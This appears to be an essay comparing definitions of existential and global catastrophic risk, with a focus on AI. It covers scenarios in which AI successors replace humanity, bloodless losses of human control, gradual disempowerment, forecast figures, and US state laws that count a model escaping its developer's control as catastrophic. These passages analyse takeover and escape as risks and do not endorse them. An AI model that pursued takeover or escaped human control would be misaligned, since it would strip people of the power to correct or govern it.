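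Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher in the latest wave, holds that an existential catastrophe would be bad because of what it did to living people, regardless of how much future value was lost. Beard and Torres think the transhumanist ideals made it harder for the field to work with outsiders, most of whom don't share them. They add, fairly, that this doesn't show the first researchers' claims were false.

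### Is it bad that nobody comes after?

Torres's position is now close to Kuhlemann's. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct, so nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered for it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, however, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

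Torres holds an equivalence view "with some qualifications". Anyone who holds this view must reject Parfit's claim that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99 per cent, because the last 1 per cent of deaths are bad in the same way as the rest. Rejecting that claim removes the main reason for treating existential catastrophe as a separate category. Even so, a superintelligent machine that killed more than eight billion people would cause the worst disaster possible. Torres adds that people who knew everything was ending might feel a despair that no ordinary disaster produces.

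But non-utilitarians can also regret Being Extinct. Hans Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility for what they do, so morality would vanish if they did. Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing something is wanting it to last, and extinction would end singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. Torres discusses both philosophers and has some sympathy with such views. They count against the charge that worrying about the lost future is just utilitarianism in disguise.

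These reasons don't support everything in Bostrom's definition, however. Cremer and Kemp observe that such reasons explain why people with many different moral views should want to avoid extinction, but not why most of what matters should lie in the far future. Someone who agreed with Jonas could be content with a small, stable population of responsible people who never invented much, which Bostrom would class as permanent stagnation.

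### Cremer and Kemp's separation

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* while working at two of the field's main research centres, at Oxford and Cambridge. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism is roughly the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run. They think few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs. When a transhumanist association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

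Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular views can be true, but they object to letting a small group's values decide which dangers everyone else should worry about, particularly now that governments have begun to listen to the field. Their best example is a world where people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, which Bostrom's definition puts in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. In the 2024 version of the paper, they write that defining existential risk by lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system".

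Ord leaves "potential" open, so his definition seems to escape much of this. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its future should be. Cremer and Kemp grant that his wording is more neutral in theory, but they think he brings the old ideals back in when he applies it. For instance, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality must see it that way. They see an advantage in Bostrom's version, because readers can see his values and reject them.

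Cremer and Kemp also doubt that Ord's two stages can come in that order, asking how people can know they have made humanity's potential safe before deciding what it is. They supply a decent answer themselves, which is that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would destroy many futures that different people consider good. People can agree to prevent those disasters without agreeing on an ideal.

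This answer fails when the protection requires giving up something people value. Bostrom has discussed very extensive surveillance as a defence against technologies that would let a few people destroy civilisation. Some would accept such surveillance, and others would see it as the beginning of the permanent dictatorship that the field is supposed to prevent. The same problem arises with AI, which Ord considers the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. Cremer and Kemp complain that he recommends research on making advanced AI safe but not delaying or stopping its development. Whether delay is a sensible precaution or a serious loss depends partly on how much one wants the future that AI might bring. No definition of "potential", including Ord's, can be neutral about that choice.

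Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject between philosophers and scientists. Philosophers would study the ethics of extinction and, separately, the ethics of different kinds of society, including what would count as an existential risk. Scientists would study how global catastrophes happen and how likely extinction is. A biologist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without deciding how bad that would be. Cremer and Kemp don't claim that the division is perfect, and they accept that all risk analysis involves some value judgements.

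Greaves considers a related idea, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested in correspondence, of defining existential catastrophe without any evaluative words. Scientists who avoid value judgements in their work might find such a definition easier to use. People with different values could also agree on which events were existential catastrophes, though they would still disagree about how bad those events were. With a value-based definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves doesn't think either kind of definition is clearly better for discussion.

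A purely descriptive definition also covers less. According to Greaves, the only ones proposed concern premature extinction, so they leave out the dictatorship. One could add factual descriptions of dictatorship and every other disaster that seems bad enough, but whoever wrote the list would be using their own values to decide what to include.

Greaves suggests using an evaluative concept to pick out the events worth studying, then studying each one in factual terms, for example by asking how AI could help a regime lock itself in. This would give Cremer and Kemp most of the separation they want without excluding dictatorship from the scientific half of the field. It leaves open who chooses the events. Cremer and Kemp want many more people to take part in that choice, through surveys and public deliberation.

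### If AI successors replace us and thrive

Suppose that conscious AI systems replace all humans, enjoy their lives, and build a rich civilisation that lasts for billions of years.

On Bostrom's definition this need not be an existential catastrophe, because the AI systems are intelligent and come from Earth. "Earth-originating intelligent life" hasn't died out, and it has done a great deal with its potential. Ord's broad use of "humanity" leads to the same verdict. Greaves gives the reasoning behind such broad terms. From an impartial point of view, humans are special because of their intelligence and their capacity for well-being, and a successor with both would be special in the same way. Her definition therefore refers to "sentient" life as well as intelligent life. She adds in a note that even a takeover by machines that feel nothing need not be a catastrophe, if the machines go on to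 create many other beings who live well.

| Definition | AI kills everyone and thrives | People freely have no children and AI thrives | AI kills everyone and feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of *Homo sapiens* | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Bostrom (2013) | No catastrophe, if the AI's future is desirable | No catastrophe, on the same condition | Catastrophe, if a world without feeling has little value |
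| Greaves | No catastrophe, if the AI's future is about as valuable as ours | No catastrophe, on the same condition | Catastrophe, unless the AI creates many beings who live well |
| Torres's 2015 repair | Catastrophe | Depends on whether we care about the AI | Catastrophe |

The case in which AI kills everyone and then thrives is another example of bad extinction, but one that doesn't involve religion. Torres remarks that on the broad definitions it would be more like genocide than "omnicide", the murder of everyone, because "humanity" would live on. Bostrom and Greaves could still condemn it as the largest mass murder in history, but not on the grounds that humanity had lost its future.

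Torres points out that this matters outside philosophy because two people can agree that we should avoid human extinction while one of them is trying to build our replacement. In July 2025 Torres quoted several people with that aim in Tech Policy Press. One looks forward to a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it rule instead of us. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, has called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) attributes a similar outlook to many leaders of the technology industry, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. In July 2026 Torres warned in The Nation that many people are getting used to the push to digitise humanity.

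The quotations show that some influential people would welcome replacement, but not that Bostrom's wording persuaded them or that most people who study existential risk agree. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) accuses Torres of lumping together very different movements and judging transhumanists in general by two of Bostrom's texts. Vilaça also objects to the label "digital eugenics", which Torres applied to a paper that Vilaça co-wrote. That paper is about what kind of successor could preserve some human value if extinction were already unavoidable. Vilaça has a personal stake but is right that asking this question is not the same as wanting humans to go extinct. The criticism doesn't affect Torres's point about the ambiguity of "human", which Vilaça counts among the interesting clues in the article.

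A definition that mentions only *Homo sapiens* would remove the ambiguity, but it would also count good extinction as a catastrophe. Most people would probably want to know how the replacement came about and whether the humans had agreed to it. Neither the species-only definition nor Bostrom's depends on these facts. On Torres's equivalence view, it matters how people die out, but not whether anyone comes after them.

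The broad definitions also imply that a takeover by AI successors may not be an existential catastrophe if the successors are conscious, but may be one of the worst possible if they aren't. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is conscious, so people might have to decide whether to hand over the world before they knew which outcome they were choosing.

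## Existential or global catastrophic risk: the choice of frame and its effect on AI priorities

People who don't want to judge AI successors or guess at the value of the far future can study global catastrophic risk instead. This is the chance of very severe harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Researchers who study existential risk and those who study global catastrophic risk worry about much the same dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They may still rank them differently, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity looks worse than a bloodless AI takeover as a global catastrophic risk, but less bad as an existential risk.

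### How large is a global catastrophe?

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They exclude an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, include a flu pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, and leave the threshold between them vague. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Existential risks are an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks.

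Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of ten million deaths is only about 0.1 per cent of everyone now alive, and other writers set much higher thresholds. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* gives no firm cut-off but notes that people have sometimes required an event to kill or seriously harm more than 10 per cent of humanity. Sundaram and Mani's (2025) review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports thresholds of 10 to 25 per cent. The top of that range is about two billion deaths, two hundred times Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure.

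Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, prefers a definition that doesn't set a minimum death toll. In *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, Baum (2018) quotes the definition he wrote with Itsuki Handoh: "the risk of crossing a large and damaging human system threshold". Civilisation is resilient if it can withstand a shock and stay in the same general state, and a global catastrophe is a shock too large for it to do so. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) call thresholds based on deaths or dollars arbitrary. They also think "existential" is a poor word for lost potential, since potential can be lost without anything ceasing to exist. But they advise against wasting time on disputes over terms.

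The US Congress defined both terms in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, limits existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. Global catastrophic risk covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Baum's institute uses similar wording, according to CSER's talk notice, *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, used both definitions in the assessment that Congress had ordered.

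The definitions disagree even about simple cases:

| Definition | Flu kills 20 million | Pandemic kills 800 million, then recovery | Permanent loss of human control, no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, global catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people's lives become much worse |
| Over 10% killed or seriously harmed | Only if it seriously harms hundreds of millions more | Yes, counting serious illness | Only if it seriously harms enough people |
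| Baum and Handoh, global catastrophe | Only if civilisation leaves its present state | Only if civilisation leaves its present state | Yes, if the change is damaging |
| US Act, global catastrophe | Arguable | Yes | Yes, if it sets civilisation back |
| US Act, existential | No | No | No |
| Bostrom (2013), existential | No | No | Yes, if it destroys most of humanity's potential |

An American official and a philosopher may therefore mean different things by "existential risk." The loss of control in the last column is existential under Bostrom's definition but can't be under the official's, however bad it is.

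### Baum's case for the broader frame

Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, calls the argument from the far future sound but points out that many people aren't moved by it. In one study, people discounted lives saved 20 years from now at 25 per cent a year and lives saved a century from now at 8 per cent. At those rates, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years or 2,200 in a hundred. Someone with those preferences won't make sacrifices for people in the far future.

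Baum therefore went through eight kinds of catastrophe, asking what could persuade such a person to act. Nearly all of these catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them protects people alive today. Many precautions also have other benefits. For example, better public health systems help with outbreaks of every size, and energy-efficient buildings save money. Baum concludes that people could reduce a large portion of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without appealing to the far future. This is a judgement from a broad survey, and Baum asks for quantitative research to test it.

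There are exceptions. Baum thinks that some burdensome measures, such as permanently blockading whole islands against disease, may make sense only for the sake of the far future. Giving up a dangerous technology is sometimes another exception, because people also lose its benefits. So the two frames might both support safety research but disagree about stopping AI development. How far they disagree depends on the size of the risk. If stopping AI cut the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, which might be reason enough even for someone who doesn't care about the far future.

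Parfit's claim about a war that kills 99 per cent of people depends on the survivors rebuilding. Baum's other argument, made with Barrett, is that survivors often wouldn't rebuild, in which case the loss could be comparable to extinction.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, tried to estimate how likely recovery is. They are fairly hopeful about farming, because survivors would have better crops than the first farmers had, and books that explain how to grow them. They are much less sure about industry, which has arisen only once, in Britain, perhaps because of a lucky combination of expensive labour, cheap coal and scientific culture. The coal and oil that were easiest to reach are gone, but survivors could use water power, mine old cities for metal and see from the ruins that industry is possible. They tentatively sketch recovery and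 permanent loss as about equally likely once industry has gone. Those odds reflect their uncertainty, but they are enough to show that nobody should take recovery for granted.

Defenders of the narrower frame can accept all this and still worry about where the effort goes. If a bad flu season and the end of humanity are put in the same category, officials will tend to work on the flu, which they understand and have statistics for. Bostrom and Cirkovic admit that even their book leans towards smaller risks that scientists have studied more.

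Baum (2018) wants more work on resilience, including refuges, food stocks and ways of producing food without sunlight, but this only partly addresses the worry. Such measures would help after a nuclear war or a volcanic winter, but would do much less after a permanent loss of control to AI, since the survivors wouldn't be free to rebuild.

### A choice between two projects

Suppose a foundation can pay for only one of two projects. Project A lowers the chance of an AI-aided pandemic that would kill 800 million people by 1 percentage point. Project B lowers the chance of a permanent loss of human control, in which nobody dies, by 0.1 percentage points.

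If the foundation counts deaths, A saves 0.01 × 800 million = 8 million people in expectation and B saves none. Suppose instead that it also counts future lives, that a trillion people could live in the future, and that a permanent loss of control would destroy all the value of their lives. B then protects the equivalent of 0.001 × 1 trillion = 1 billion lives. If *q* is the chance that humanity never recovers from the pandemic, A protects 0.01 × *q* × 1 trillion future lives as well as the 8 million people it saves directly.

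| Chance of never recovering (*q*) | A protects | B protects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 million | 1 billion |
| 1% | 108 million | 1 billion |
| 10% | about 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 50% | about 5 billion | 1 billion |

The two projects are equally valuable when *q* is about 10 per cent. This result hardly depends on the assumption of a trillion future lives. If there were ten thousand times as many, the future benefits of both projects would grow ten thousandfold and the break-even point would stay at about 10 per cent. People who disagree greatly about how long humanity will last can therefore still agree about which project to fund.

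They are more likely to disagree about *q*. Under the 2019 sketch, a 10 per cent chance of never recovering would require about a 20 per cent chance that the pandemic destroys industry, followed by an even chance that industry never returns. Twenty per cent seems high, because a pandemic leaves buildings and machines standing and nine people in ten would survive this one. The Black Death killed a much larger share of Europeans, and Europe recovered. But industry could fail because too few people turn up to run farms, ports and power stations, and modern supply chains have never faced a shortage like that. A government might also take emergency powers during the pandemic and never give them back. That loss would be permanent even if the factories kept running, so it belongs in *q* as well.

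On these figures, B looks better to anyone who counts future lives fully, but two of the assumptions behind them favour B. First, a world without human control might still contain a lot of good. If it kept half the value of the future, B would protect only 500 million lives, and A would match it at a *q* of about 5 per cent. Second, B's 0.1-point reduction in risk is much harder to believe than A's 1-point reduction. People know how to stockpile masks and develop vaccines, but nobody has much evidence about how much a given project reduces the chance of losing control of AI. If B achieves only 0.01 points, A needs a *q* of only about 1 per cent.

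### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasters have estimated some of the relevant probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts. Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The participants argued with each other for months and then gave their chances for each event by 2100. The medians were:

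| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Specialists: catastrophe | Specialists: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear war depends on the choice of frame. They judged nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. The specialists in each field put AI first on both measures.

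These forecasts are out of date. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Long debate did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. A loss of control in which nobody died would meet neither threshold, so the tournament provides no information about Project B.

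A 2025 study by the same institute offers newer evidence on the danger behind Project A. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent a year. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies also adopted strong safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A hundred thousand deaths is far below any threshold for a global catastrophe, so these numbers can't simply replace the ones in the example. But the experts seem to think that AI could raise the risk considerably and that known precautions would prevent most of the increase.

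AI researchers have answered a question that comes closer to Bostrom's definition. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey took place in late 2023. Different respondents saw different versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power:

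- Asked whether future advances in AI would cause it, the median respondent gave 5 per cent.
- Asked whether it would come about because humans could not control advanced AI, the median respondent gave 10 per cent.
- With a limit of 100 years on the first question, the median was again 5 per cent.

The second result can't be right if the first one is, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent is therefore a reason not to rely heavily on either number. All three versions of the question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers how many respondents feared that humans would survive but lose power.

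Baum is more sceptical about an early takeover. On a web page from July 2026, Baum (2026) calls an imminent takeover unlikely but the uncertainty worrying. This view rests partly on a 2024 paper in which Baum set out seven conditions for a takeover and found that the language models of the time met none of them. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so that finding is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

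### Losing control slowly

The forecasting tournament and Project B both treat the catastrophe as an event that either happens or doesn't. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that this leaves out risks that build up gradually. She distinguishes decisive risk, the familiar kind in which a very capable AI system suddenly overpowers humanity, from accumulative risk, which grows out of smaller harms. For example, AI makes manipulation and surveillance easier, unsettles the economy, and gives attackers new ways into computer networks. Each harm weakens society's ability to deal with the others, until a shock that people could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

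If this is right, the two frames differ less than they seem to, because researchers who work on disinformation or network security would be reducing existential risk without calling it that. *q* in the earlier example would also be higher, since a society that AI had already weakened would be less likely to recover from a pandemic. But the argument holds only if the harms reinforce each other faster than people can repair them. Banks respond to fraud and voters sometimes remove bad governments, so a long list of harms isn't enough to show that they would lead to collapse.

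Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a more gradual route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends and ordinary people lose much of their bargaining power. Some oil states already show this pattern, since a government funded by oil has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by their taxes. Losses of economic and political power also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from AI can lobby for favorable laws, which can then shift more of the economy to AI.

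This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Each step might look sensible to the person who takes it, such as a manager who replaces a slow department with AI.

One reason for doubt is that people would have AI on their side too. A voter with a loyal and very capable AI adviser might see the danger early and demand a share of the new wealth while votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company or country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind competitors that don't. That is plausible where rivals are closely matched, but much less so where a few governments can enforce common rules. Much therefore depends on whether people make such rules while they still have the power to do so.

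Gradual disempowerment is hard to fit into any definition that requires a date or a death toll. Bostrom's definition covers it if the final state is permanent and wastes most of humanity's potential. Baum and Handoh's also covers it, because civilisation ends up in a different and worse state, even though nobody could say on which day it crossed the threshold. A rule that counts only deaths excludes it, so a foundation that used such a rule to choose between projects would overlook it.

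### What the law counts as catastrophic

Lawmakers have mostly chosen definitions that a court could apply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things:

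- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It then agreed with the governor on amendments that matched the definition to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

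The thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage are very low by the standards of this field. Bostrom and Cirkovic's global catastrophe kills 10 million people, and they give $10 billion in damage as clearly too small. A low threshold makes sense in a safety law, because regulators want to hear about a model that helped kill dozens of people before another model helps kill millions. Both laws clearly cover Project A's pandemic.

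Project B's loss of control fits the laws' definition of catastrophic risk poorly. Both laws mention AI that escapes human control, but the escape counts as a catastrophic risk only if it threatens deaths, injuries or property damage in a single incident. A bloodless and orderly takeover might involve none of these. Gradual disempowerment and the slow build-up of harms that Kasirzadeh describes involve no single incident. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove could also fall outside the definition if it did so without a cyberattack or a massacre.

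The federal Act of 2022 uses the wider definition, and a permanent loss of human control could certainly "set back human civilization". But the Act requires government officials, not AI developers, to assess global catastrophic risk, and after the first report they must send Congress a new one only every ten years.
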